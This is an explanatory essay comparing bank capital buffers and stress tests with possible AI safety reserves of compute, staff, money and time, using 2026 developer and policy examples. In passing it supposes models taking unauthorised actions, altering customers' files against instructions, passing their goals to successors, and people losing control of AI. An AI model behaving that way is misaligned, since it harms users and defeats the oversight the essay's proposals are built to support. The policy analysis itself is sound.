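# Bank capital buffers and stress tests as models for AI safety reserves

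## How bank capital, buffers and stress tests work

Bank capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses first. Regulators set a minimum, add a buffer that banks may use up in bad times and, for the largest banks, calculate whether the total would be enough to survive a severe recession. Most of the present rules come from Basel III, an international agreement that followed the financial crisis of 2007–2009. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a standing body of national regulators, drew up the agreement, and each country writes the committee's standards into its own rules.

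The companies that build the most capable AI models have a related problem. A model may misbehave when stopping or repairing it is expensive, and a company that has not provided for that cost has a reason to leave the model running. Bank rules may offer a remedy because they make firms provide for losses in advance. Whether any of these rules would suit AI companies depends on how they work in banking.

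### What capital is

A bank's balance sheet shows what the bank owns and where the money for it came from. A bank might have $1,000 million in assets, made up of $200 million in government bonds, $400 million in home mortgages and $400 million in loans to companies. Depositors and other creditors supplied $940 million. The remaining $60 million came from the owners, who bought shares and left past profits in the business. This $60 million is the bank's capital, which always equals its assets minus what it owes.

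If companies then default on loans worth 24, the bank's assets fall to 976. Its debts stay at 940, so the owners' stake shrinks to 36 and the depositors lose nothing. A loss of more than 60 would make the bank insolvent, meaning it would owe more than it owns.

The bank lent out the 60 or bought bonds with it, together with the depositors' money, so none of it sits in a vault. Bankers and journalists still speak of "holding" capital, and Admati and Hellwig (2024), in *The Parade of the Bankers' New Clothes Continues*, put that phrase first in a list of 44 mistaken claims about banking. They recall that when Britain debated tougher rules in 2010, the British Bankers' Association warned that 700 billion pounds more capital would mean 700 billion pounds less lending. That would follow if banks had to deposit the money at the Bank of England, but a bank can meet a capital requirement by selling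 new shares and can lend out the proceeds.

Cash does not absorb losses the way capital does, either. In Admati and Hellwig's example, a bank has 97 billion dollars of deposits and 3 billion of equity (the usual name for capital in other industries), and holds 15 billion of its assets in cash. It loses 4 billion on its loans and other investments. This leaves 96 billion in assets against 97 billion of debt, so the bank is insolvent even though it still has all its cash. If it had started with 85 billion of deposits and 15 billion of equity, the same loss would have left it with 11 billion of equity and able to keep borrowing.

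Banks do hold reserves, meaning cash and deposits at the central bank. Reserves, together with government bonds and other securities that a bank can sell quickly, make up its liquid assets. Capital absorbs losses, while liquid assets protect a bank when depositors want their money back sooner than it can collect on its loans. A bank with plenty of capital can still run short of cash, and central banks stand ready to lend to it when it does. In practice, losses and withdrawals can occur together. After depositors ran from Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, some commentators concluded that capital had been irrelevant. Admati and Hellwig reply that the bank had unacknowledged losses of more than 8% of its assets, which was more than its equity.

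### Risk-weighted assets and the capital ratio

The same 60 of capital gives far more protection to a bank full of government bonds than to one full of doubtful loans. Regulators therefore multiply the value of each asset by a weight for its riskiness, and the sum is the bank's risk-weighted assets. *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), a primer from the US Congressional Research Service, lists weights of 0% for government bonds, 20% for claims on other American banks, 50% for most first mortgages on homes, 100% for most corporate loans, and 150% for many loans more than 90 days overdue.

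So the bonds in the example count for nothing, the mortgages for 200 and the company loans for 400, and risk-weighted assets come to 600. The capital ratio divides capital by that figure:

60 / 600 = 10%

The same capital is only 6% of unweighted assets. A risk weight is easy to confuse with the capital requirement, which is the weight multiplied by the required ratio and the value of the assets. If the rules require a 6% ratio, 100 dollars of assets with a 20% weight need 1.20 dollars of capital (6% × 20% × 100).

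The full Basel calculation adds amounts for trading losses and for operational risk, which covers losses from failed processes, systems or people. Because weights can be wrong, and banks gain by choosing assets whose weights are too low, US regulators also apply a leverage ratio. This ratio of capital to unweighted assets must be at least 4% for most banks.

### The minimum and the buffers

Basel III has three minimum capital requirements, which banks must meet at all times. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* sets them at 4.5% of risk-weighted assets for common equity (ordinary shares and retained profits), 6% when certain perpetual instruments that rank just above shares count as well, and 8% when some long-term subordinated debt counts too. To keep the example simple, suppose that the 940 from creditors includes 9 of the perpetual instruments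 and 12 of the subordinated debt. Those are 1.5% and 2% of risk-weighted assets, exactly enough to fill the gaps between the three minimums, so the example only needs to track common equity.

The capital conservation buffer adds 2.5% of risk-weighted assets to the 4.5% minimum, also in common equity, so a bank needs 7% to be free of restrictions. If it falls below 4.5%, regulators start to intervene in how it is run. Between 4.5% and 7%, it can keep lending as before, and the only automatic restriction is on dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses.

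The Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum* divides the buffer into four equal bands, each of which sets the share of earnings that a bank must keep.

| Common equity as a share of risk-weighted assets | Share of earnings the bank must keep |
|---|---|
| 4.5% to 5.125% | 100% |
| Above 5.125%, up to 5.75% | 80% |
| Above 5.75%, up to 6.375% | 60% |
| Above 6.375%, up to 7.0% | 40% |
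| Above 7.0% | 0% |

Before its loss, the example bank had a ratio of 10%, and these rules did not limit its payouts. The loss of 24 leaves 36 of common equity, or 6% of 600. (Strictly, the defaulted loans should also drop out of risk-weighted assets, which gives 36 / 576, or 6.25%, in the same band.) The bank is still 1.5 points above the minimum, but it is inside the buffer and must keep at least 60% of its earnings. If it then has 5 of distributable profit, it must keep at least 3 and may pay out up to 2. Keeping 3 raises the ratio to 6.5%, where the share it must keep falls to 40%. A bank in the buffer with no positive earnings may make no net payouts, so the example bank probably pays no dividend in the year of the loss. These limits apply without a decision by any official. A bank may pay out more than they allow if it raises the extra amount from private investors.

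The Committee deliberately made the restrictions mild at the top of the range, because harsh ones would turn the buffer into a new, higher minimum. It wants banks to let their capital fall into the range when they take losses. To prevent abuse, supervisors can set a time limit for a bank that keeps its capital in the range merely to win market share. A bank that has run down its buffer also may not justify generous dividends by predicting a recovery, since shareholders and staff, rather than depositors, should bear the risk that the prediction is wrong.

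A loss of 36 instead of 24 would take the bank to 4%, below the minimum. Under US rules for prompt corrective action, the bank then cannot pay dividends and has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital. It needs approval for acquisitions, new branches and new lines of business, and it can grow only as far as the plan allows. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of total assets, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation may eventually take it over and sell or liquidate it.

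Two further layers extend the conservation buffer. The first is the countercyclical buffer, which national regulators can set at up to 2.5% when they judge that excessive credit growth is building up risk. They announce increases up to 12 months ahead, but they can remove the buffer immediately when the risk materializes, and banks may then use the capital to absorb losses. With the full 2.5% in force, the bands run from 4.5% to 9.5%, and the example bank at 6% would have to keep 80% of its earnings instead of 60%. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US rate has always been zero.

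The other layer is a surcharge for global systemically important banks, those whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. The Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* sets it at 1% to 3.5% of risk-weighted assets, depending on a score for each bank's importance. If a bank reaches the top bracket, the Committee will add a higher one, so that even the largest bank has a reason not to become more important. American regulators go further than Basel. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists a surcharge of 4.5% for JPMorgan Chase. Adding the 4.5% minimum and a 2.5% buffer brings the bank's total requirement to 11.5%. The Bank for International Settlements' *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* finds that minimum requirements are consistent across the world, while buffers and supervisory additions vary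 from country to country.

### How a stress test sets a bank's buffer

A supervisory stress test is a regulator-led calculation of how a firm would fare in a specified bad scenario, with consequences for firms that fare poorly. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs one every year for most banks with 100 billion dollars or more in assets. It writes a scenario, which for 2026 was a severe global recession with added stress in property and corporate debt, then estimates each bank's losses, revenues and expenses and how far its capital would fall. The result sets the bank's stress capital buffer, which replaces the flat 2.5% buffer. The new buffer must cover the projected losses and planned dividends and can never be less than 2.5%. If the example bank were projected to lose 24 of capital, or 4% of risk-weighted assets, and planned dividends worth 0.3%, its buffer would be 4.3% and its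 total requirement 8.8%, which its actual 10% satisfies. In the Federal Reserve figures for 2026, JPMorgan Chase is at the 2.5% floor, Morgan Stanley at 4.3% and DB USA, Deutsche Bank's American holding company, at 11.5%. The Federal Reserve has frozen these buffers until 2027 while it takes public comments on its models. From 2028, according to the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026), it will set each buffer from the average of a bank's two latest tests.

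### Why states impose capital rules

Left to themselves, banks borrow far more than other companies do. According to Admati and Hellwig, banks typically fund much less than 10% of their investments with equity, while healthy companies outside finance rarely fund less than 25% that way, even though no rule stops them from borrowing more.

Limited liability is part of the explanation, because shareholders can lose no more than they put in. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, of which the owners supplied 3, and is offered a gamble with an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 12. The gamble loses 1 on average. But the owners gain 10 if it succeeds and lose only their 3 if it fails, so they gain 3.5 on average. If it fails, the bank's lenders lose the other 9. Had the owners supplied 15, they would bear the whole loss of 12 and would lose 1 on average. Capital therefore changes which risks owners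 want to take, as well as covering losses afterwards.

Ordinary lenders would charge a reckless borrower more. Bank depositors have little reason to, because the state insures them up to a limit and governments have also rescued banks in past crises. Admati and Hellwig argue that these guarantees let banks borrow at artificially low rates. Taxes also favor borrowing, since a company can deduct interest from its taxable profit but not dividends.

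Bankers object that equity is expensive because shareholders demand higher returns than depositors, and that stricter rules therefore make loans more expensive. Admati and Hellwig answer that the return shareholders demand depends on how much risk each dollar of equity carries, which falls as the amount of equity rises. They argue that much of the remaining cost to banks comes from losing tax relief and subsidies that taxpayers now fund. They think that equity of at least 15% of total assets would make banks significantly safer. American policy is moving the other way. The Congressional Research Service describes a series of final and proposed rules since 2025 that would together lower the amount of capital banks must have.

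Bank failures also hurt people who never dealt with the bank. Banks short of capital in a recession may suddenly cut lending, which deepens the recession, and one failure can cause others, as happened in the Great Depression. The public then loses income or pays for a rescue. US regulators needed explicit legal power to act on this reasoning. In 1983 an appeals court held that weak capital alone did not justify an order against a bank, and that November Congress gave regulators clear authority over capital levels.

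### What correcting an AI model involves

A frontier developer trains the most capable general-purpose AI models and usually earns money by selling access to them. Some of those models will misbehave, for instance by helping a user commit a crime or by taking unauthorised actions. Correction means anything the developer does to change or stop such a model. The developer can restrict the model by switching off a feature or refusing certain customers, roll it back to an earlier version, retrain it, withdraw it from sale, or shut down every copy, including those its own staff rely on. All of these can reduce revenue. Customers who pay by use stop paying when the model is gone, and those who built products on it may move to a competitor for good. A rollback gives everyone a weaker product, and retraining takes computing power that could have served customers or trained the next model. The loss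 is largest for the most widely used model, where the harm from leaving it alone may also be largest. A bank loses money on a defaulted loan whatever its managers do, but much of the cost of correction arises only when the developer acts, so a developer can put it off by waiting.

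## What an AI developer could hold in reserve

A developer that knows correcting a misbehaving model will take substantial resources could set some aside in advance. This safety reserve could consist of money, computing power, time or staff. People use the term loosely for different arrangements. A developer might set money aside to compensate people its models harm, keep some chips and engineers free to repair a faulty model, or wait a fixed time before putting a new one to use. It might also use the term for a promise to spend a steady fraction of its budget on safety work.

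The bank rules suggest distinguishing buffers, safety shares and bonds by what each provides on an ordinary day and on a bad one. A bank's buffer is intact on an ordinary day, and the bank can use it on a bad day and rebuild it afterwards. A safety share is a fixed fraction of computing power or budget that a developer must spend on safety work as it comes in, so nothing is left over for a bad day. A bond provides nothing on either day, because it pays out only after somebody has shown that the model caused harm.

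| What the developer provides | What it protects | When it comes into use | What happens afterwards | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money for harm | People the model injures, and taxpayers | After the harm, when a claim succeeds | The developer must refill the fund | Ask the insurer or trustee that holds the money |
| Free computing power and staff | The developer's ability to repair a model | When the developer finds a fault | The developer releases them again after the repair | Order the developer to free them and time how long it takes |
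| A compulsory wait | The chance to test a model before anyone relies on it | With every new model, faulty or not | The next model starts a new wait | Compare dated logs of training and use |
| A safety share | Routine safety work | Every day | The next day's spending replaces it | Audit the accounts, including what counts as safety |

Only the spare computing power and staff already pass the test. Money could also pass if the developer kept cash to replace the revenue it loses while a model is off the market. A bond for victims cannot be used to replace lost revenue, because it protects victims only if the developer cannot spend it.

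### A running cost at OpenAI

In August 2026 OpenAI introduced new monitoring of its most capable models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will absorb this cost instead of charging customers for it. If the 20% is added to the computing power used by the monitored work, a job that used to take 100 units now takes 120, and monitoring accounts for 20 / 120, or about 17%, of the total. Monitoring would have to add 25% to reach a 20% share. The figure is therefore not comparable with OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give 20% of its computing power to safety research.

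By the test above, the monitor is a running cost. It is valuable because it may well reveal a fault. But the chips that run it are in use on bad days as well as ordinary ones, so OpenAI could use them for a repair only by switching off the monitor when it knew something was wrong.

Running costs such as monitoring are also an obvious target for cuts when money is short. The Next Web reports that OpenAI does not expect a profit until at least 2030 and has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure. A bank in trouble is allowed to use its buffer if it accepts limits on dividends, but a developer in trouble that cuts its monitoring has stopped doing something it needs.

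### Free computing power and staff

Just as a bank can put its capital to use, a developer can run experiments on its spare computing power, provided that it can stop them at short notice without breaking a promise to a customer.

Suppose a regulator tells a developer with 1,000 units of computing power to keep 50 on monitoring at all times and another 100 on work that it can interrupt within a day. The 50 are a minimum requirement. The 100 are a buffer, and the developer may use all of them to repair a fault, but it may not start training a larger model until it has restored the buffer. Like limits on a bank's dividends, this ban gives the developer a reason to rebuild the buffer without interrupting service to existing customers. The ban would have to be fairly mild, for the reason the Basel Committee gave when it designed the bands that set banks' dividend limits. If the penalty for using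 the buffer were too harsh, the developer would treat all 150 units as the minimum and leave the fault unrepaired.

Staff are harder to keep in this way. The evidence from 2026 is that developers borrow them from other work when they need them. Fortune (2026), reporting on a pause at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a transfer of about 150 product engineers to security work that began in April. By the end of November, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic had moved dozens more technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving over 100 others, some of them senior technical leaders. (Alignment is the work of making a model's behavior match what people intend.)

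These transfers are like a bank selling new shares after a loss. They help, but they come late and depend on what managers think they can spare. A staff buffer would be engineers who already know how to diagnose and repair the models, who do other work in normal times, and whose managers have agreed in advance to release them. An outsider can count chips fairly easily, but someone has to call the engineers in to find out whether they would come.

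### Time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that developers had to slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention had time to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he rejected a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also set out principles for a law and described steps that Anthropic was taking by itself.

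Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, no incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if it is dissatisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The company also held back the full internal use of one frontier model and the general release of others. Smaller research projects continue and, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), will recover some of the lost time but far from all of it.

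Anthropic did not have six weeks of slack in its schedule, so the delay reduced its lead over its competitors. Amodei calls the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and American models are usually six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

A lead over competitors behaves somewhat like a buffer, since a company can use it up when it has a problem and rebuild it afterwards. But no outsider can measure it reliably, and the company in second place, which may be the one cutting corners, has no lead to use.

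Anthropic's other commitment is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. It may use the model for security, alignment and safety work as soon as it has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. He is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. He says they cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

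Capability research continues during the wait with the previous model's help. Suppose researchers work at twice their unaided speed with the previous model and two and a half times with the new one. In a 14-day wait, they do 28 days' worth of unaided work instead of 35, and they could make up the missing seven in 2.8 days at the new speed. A 90-day wait would set them back 45 days of unaided work, or 18 days at the new speed. Safety researchers already have the new model during the wait, which gives them a small head start.

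In banking terms, the 14-day wait is a minimum requirement. It applies whether or not the model has a fault, and Anthropic would break the rule by waiting less. A wait contains a buffer only if it is longer than routine testing needs. If tests take 10 days and uncover a fault that takes 20 more to repair, a 14-day wait leaves the developer 16 days behind its plan, and somebody will ask whether the fault matters. A 60-day wait covers both the tests and the repair, so reporting the fault does not delay the plan.

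Outsiders can check very little of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile newsletter article from techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. The essay also doesn't provide for a published log of which jobs use a new model during the 14 days. These objections are fair, but the article partly answers the first. It concludes that something did move, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk.

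Amodei's remedy is to embed independent evaluators inside AI developers, with access like an employee's. According to UA.News' *OpenAI та Anthropic пропонують сповільнити розвиток ШІ* (2026), he modeled this on bank supervision, where officials work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators could read the logs. The nonprofit METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has already spent more than two months inside Anthropic, although techtrenches.dev notes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the idea but thinks that developers, wanting to protect their intellectual property, have not given evaluators everything they promised. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right to see confidential records.

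People also disagree about whether to fix the length of a wait. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that pacing should mean enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that pacing must be "predictable, verifiable" and cover every frontier developer.

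A fixed waiting period is easy to verify but may have little to do with how long a repair takes. Waiting until the developer meets a safety standard fits the problem better, but a developer under commercial pressure is a poor judge of whether it has met the standard. American bank rules combine the two approaches by setting a minimum capital buffer and requiring a larger one after a bad stress test result. A developer could likewise face a fixed minimum wait that an outside evaluator extends when tests find a problem.

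An observer quoted by Axios thinks market pressure will help determine how long voluntary pauses last. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. This is weak evidence that delaying training costs a developer little, because the stock joined several global indexes the same day and index funds had to buy it.

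### Margins before a danger threshold

Several developers publish scaling policies, their own rules for the safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. OpenAI's policy, for example, requires the strictest safeguards for models at its highest level of risk even during development, and work must stop until those safeguards exist. A developer that discovers it has already reached such a level is too late to prepare. It can avoid this by setting its tests to trigger a warning at a level below the one it considers dangerous. The gap between the two levels is a safety margin.

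In its first scaling policy, from 2023, Anthropic called the gap between the alarm and the danger threshold a safety buffer. It committed to repeating its tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The buffer has to be larger than the progress a developer expects between two rounds of tests. Otherwise a model could be below the alarm in one round and above the danger threshold in the next.

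Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it completes 80% of the tasks in a test, and sets its alarm at 60%. If scores rise by 5 points a month, the developer has four months to prepare after the alarm, but only two if they rise by 10. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, so a margin that seemed generous in 2025 could now give half the warning under the same policy. A test may also understate what a model can do. If the true score is 10 points higher than the measured one, half of the margin is already gone when the alarm sounds.

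Such a margin looks more like a bank's buffer than a 14-day wait does, because a model is allowed to enter it and new duties follow when it does. But ordinary progress uses up the margin, and the developer cannot rebuild it as a bank rebuilds its buffer by retaining earnings. It can only finish the safeguards and prepare for the next threshold. The margin also sets aside no money, chips or engineers, so a developer that reaches the alarm with nobody free to build the safeguards cannot use its four months' notice.

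### A fault in the best-selling model

Suppose a developer finds that its most popular model sometimes ignores instructions and alters customers' files. The model earns 10 million dollars a day. The developer has 1,000 units of computing power, of which 500 serve this model, 100 serve other products, 300 train a successor and 100 run experiments that it can interrupt. The repair will take 3,000 unit-days, equivalent to 100 units for 30 days.

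Withdrawing the model would free the 500 units that were serving it. If those chips are also suitable for training, the repair would take six days and cost the developer 60 million dollars in sales, plus any later losses from customers who never return. Adding the 100 interruptible units would shorten the repair by only one day, so a reserve of computing power matters less than one might expect when a developer withdraws a model completely.

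The reserve matters more if the developer rolls the model back and keeps customers on an earlier version, because all 500 units stay busy. The 100 interruptible units can finish the repair in 30 days, or in seven and a half if the developer also stops training the successor. Without a reserve, those 100 units would probably have been training the successor too, and the developer would get no repair unless it was willing to interrupt that work. The reserve adds no chips, but it settles in advance which work will be interrupted, much as bank capital settles in advance whose money is lost. The earlier version is also part of the reserve, so the developer must have kept it ready to run.

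None of the other arrangements helps as much on that day. The 14-day wait ended before the sales began. Safety teams funded by a steady share may have found the fault and will understand it best, but they already have full-time work. A bond will compensate the owners of the files. A compulsory wait before release would do more than Anthropic's to catch such a fault early, but it could make matters worse if the obvious repair were to replace the model with its finished successor. The faulty model would then stay on sale for another 60 days unless the rule exempted repairs or required a rollback in the meantime.

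There is still a good case for holding money. A frontier developer earns back much of the cost of training a model in the few months before competitors match it, so lost sales are probably a more common reason for hesitating to correct a model than a shortage of chips. Cash that covered $60 million of lost sales would weaken that reason. Cash is also easy to verify, and a developer can use it to rent computing power or refund customers. A rule requiring money for correction, separate from any money for victims, would be worth serious consideration.

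But a developer cannot quickly buy everything it needs, such as engineers who know its internal systems. Anthropic raised about 81 billion dollars when it listed its shares on 19 November, and eleven days later its next training run was still not due to start until January. According to Amodei, the company needed better security and alignment, and the work involved moving staff and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. For a fault that engineers know how to repair, trained staff, a fallback model and slack in the schedule would probably help more than the same money held in a fund.

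Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, also objects to relying on time as a reserve. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risks of superintelligent AI very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably need an international agreement. If he is right, no company could build up enough time by itself. His argument concerns a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve, unlike that of a model that alters files. A developer that found a fault nobody knew how to fix in its best-selling model would have to keep the model off sale indefinitely and do without the revenue, rather than plan for a six-day repair.

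## Required shares of computing power or budget for safety work

A developer cannot solve an open research problem immediately by spending more money, so the research has to begin long before the answer is needed. Several researchers have therefore proposed a legal minimum for the share of computing power or budget that every frontier developer devotes to safety work. The minimum is meant to make faults rarer and to supply methods for repairing them.

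### The case for a legal minimum

Safety work benefits people who do not pay for it. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) points out that if a developer publishes a better way of finding out how a model reaches its answers, its competitors can use the method for free. Suppose the research costs 10 million dollars, saves the developer and each of four rivals 4 million in future losses, and spares the public 30 million in harm. The benefits total 50 million, but the developer would lose 6 million by doing the research.

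Competition also discourages safety work, because chips that run safety experiments cannot train the next model, and a developer that falls behind may lose customers. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites reports that OpenAI rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model in 2024 to stay ahead of competitors. An internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's own limit for harmful persuasion. This case shows competitive pressure affecting safety testing, but one rushed test is weak evidence that competition reduces safety research in general.

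A minimum that binds every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage of moving computing power to safety. If two developers each use 500 units for capability research (making models more capable) and one moves 100 units to safety, it competes with 400 against 500. If the law makes both move 100, each has 400, so both slow down but neither falls behind the other. A developer that already exceeds the minimum gains on a rival that has to move computing power to meet it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for mandatory safety rules as well as voluntary slowdowns, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

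This reasoning does not apply to rivals the law does not cover. An American minimum would not bind a Chinese developer, so Congress could not set it much higher than the American lead over China allows. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance.

### What developers have promised and spent

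In October 2023 three Turing Award winners, a Nobel laureate and more than a dozen other academics asked companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development funding on safety and ethical use. Insurance Journal lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kahneman among them. The group also asked governments to make companies legally liable for foreseeable and preventable harms from frontier AI.

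Three months earlier, OpenAI had itself pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to the problem of keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control. Less than a year after the pledge, as ARI recounts, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible and its two leaders resigned. One of them wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Arbel puts the share the team received at 1% to 2%.

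Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it would have given safety work much less than 20% of its computing power, because the pledge covered only what it had secured by mid-2023. A developer that has 100 units in the year of such a pledge and doubles its computing power every year would have 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 unit-years over four years. Reserving 20 units for the whole period would use 80 unit-years, or 5.3% of the total. If the developer meant a single amount of 20 unit-years spread over the period, the share would be 1.3%. A legal minimum would have to be a share of current computing power, or growth would shrink the reserved share every year.

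The best recent measurement is Anthropic's September 2026 estimate that safety took about 6% of its research compute during one week of the year. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that the estimate uses best-effort labels, so it depends heavily on how people classified each job. The 6% is also a share of research compute alone. According to Anthropic's filing for its share sale, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. If research had taken all of the other 73%, safety would have been about 4.4% of the total.

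Anthropic's safety share of computing power is less than a fifth of the share the academics asked for, but the two are not directly comparable because the academics wanted a third of funding, which includes salaries. For example, a developer might spend $80 of every $100 in its research budget on computing power and $20 on staff. If it devotes 6% of the computing power and a quarter of the staff to safety, safety receives 9.8% of the budget, which is more than the compute share but still far short of a third.

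### The AI Futures Project's minimums

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, published a more detailed proposal in August 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* presents four options for slowing AI development, one of which sets minimum shares of computing power. In its example, a frontier developer would use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers, and would either use at least 25% for safety research or give that share to nonprofit safety groups. At most 5% would be left for capability research.

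The safety share would start at around 5%, low enough that little would be lost even if developers secretly spent all of it on capabilities. The government would raise the share once the arrangement seemed to be producing real safety progress. Developers would have to publish the code and results of everything they ran on the chips set aside for safety. The group thinks regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, but publication means they mostly would not have to. A developer that used the chips to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor.

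Requiring a safety team to publish its code may discourage it from experimenting on the company's production systems, since competitors could copy them. Its results may then not apply to the models people use. The group would let outside auditors with full access to the underlying records approve exceptions case by case.

The 70% minimum would cause most of the slowdown, and it is probably also easier to check. Gan cites research showing that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or running one for users. The AI Futures Project notes that developers could get around the rule if an outside company bought access to the model, used it to generate training data and sold them the data. To prevent this, developers would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

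| Figure | Share of what | What counts as safety |
|---|---|---|
| At least a third (academics, 2023) | Research and development funding of companies and governments | Safety and ethical use |
| 20% (OpenAI's pledge, 2023) | Computing power secured by mid-2023, over four years | Controlling AI much smarter than people |
| About 6% (Anthropic's estimate, 2026) | Research compute in one week | Jobs labeled as safety |
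| 5%, later 25% (AI Futures Project, 2026) | All computing power | Research with published code and results |

The group doesn't regard fixed shares as the best policy. Most of the extra time they provide comes while models are still fairly weak, and the group would rather have it later, when models are more dangerous and could also help more with safety research. Fixed shares also do nothing to encourage developers to correct problems. If a developer caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, the group would want the developer to withdraw the model, but the developer could meet every compute minimum without doing so. On the other hand, a share that is the same for every company gives a government little opportunity to punish a company it dislikes.

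### Who should give up the computing power

To run more safety research, a developer has to take chips from customers or from capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to compare the two options.

The model has one developer, whose computing power doubles every six months. At first the developer uses 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. It already has AI that can fully automate coding, and 18 months later it will have AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every intellectual task. If nothing changes, the probability that people permanently lose control of AI before then is 75%. Half of this risk grows with the time the developer spends at each level of capability, and the other half depends only on how much capability it adds.

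In Gan's model, safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of the learning happens regardless of the safety share, for instance by studying models already in use. The other half rises with the square root of the share, so doubling it from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Gan then imagines a regulator that tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe under two limits: customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no advance may be delayed by more than 12 months.

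With a constant split and all the extra safety computing power taken from customers, the regulator can raise the safety share to 14.8%. Customers keep 35.2% of the computing power instead of 45%. They lose more than a fifth of their computing power but only 11.5% of its value, because they give up the least valuable uses first. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%. A better rule starts with more than a third of computing power in safety and reduces the share in steps, until it is back at 5% halfway up the scale of capability. This lowers the probability to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against almost all of the danger still to come. If the initial probability is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

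Taking the chips from capability research instead would reduce the danger by about 25% more for each percentage point moved, since progress slows and safety knowledge has longer to accumulate. But customers would wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research no longer needs at the end of the 18 months. Taking the extra safety compute from customers now is better if they could use all of those chips at once, while slowing research is better if they could use none of them. The two options break even when customers would end up with 63.5% of all computing power.

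The answer also depends on how much capability research a developer already does. A developer with a very large research program can give up a percentage point of its computing power with little delay. Once research takes more than 64% of computing power, slowing it costs less than serving fewer customers, however many chips customers could use later. Anthropic uses 73% of its computing power for purposes other than serving paying customers, which is above that threshold. Gan concludes that, on those figures, extra safety compute should come from capability research, but acknowledges that the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be lower.

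Gan's percentages come from a model and depend on numbers that nobody has measured. The 75% starting probability of catastrophe comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it only as an example. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce that probability to 40%, a figure from the same example. A rule can look effective against the 75% starting point because Gan assumes that safety research is effective. In a version where the danger continues after the 18 months, a constant safety share of 14.5% reduces the probability of catastrophe only from 99.98% to 99.25%. Gan also assumes that the regulator can see what every chip is doing and that the developer obeys.

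The model is more useful for working out what a proposal implies. The AI Futures Project assumes that its 25% of published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of ordinary capability research, for an effective total of 10%. In Gan's equations, cutting capability research's share from 50% to 10% slows research to about 45% of its previous speed at any given level of capability and computing power. The 18 months become roughly 28, a delay of about 10 months, which is within Gan's limit of 12.

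The two also disagree about timing. Gan wants safety research early relative to customer use, while the AI Futures Project puts most value on time late in the process. Which timing is better depends largely on how quickly safety research improves when better models help with it. In Gan's model, starting later can be better only if safety research becomes more than about three times as productive over the period. An increase of that size seems plausible if AI systems are about to become as good at research as the AI Futures Project expects.

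### Safety work that also sells

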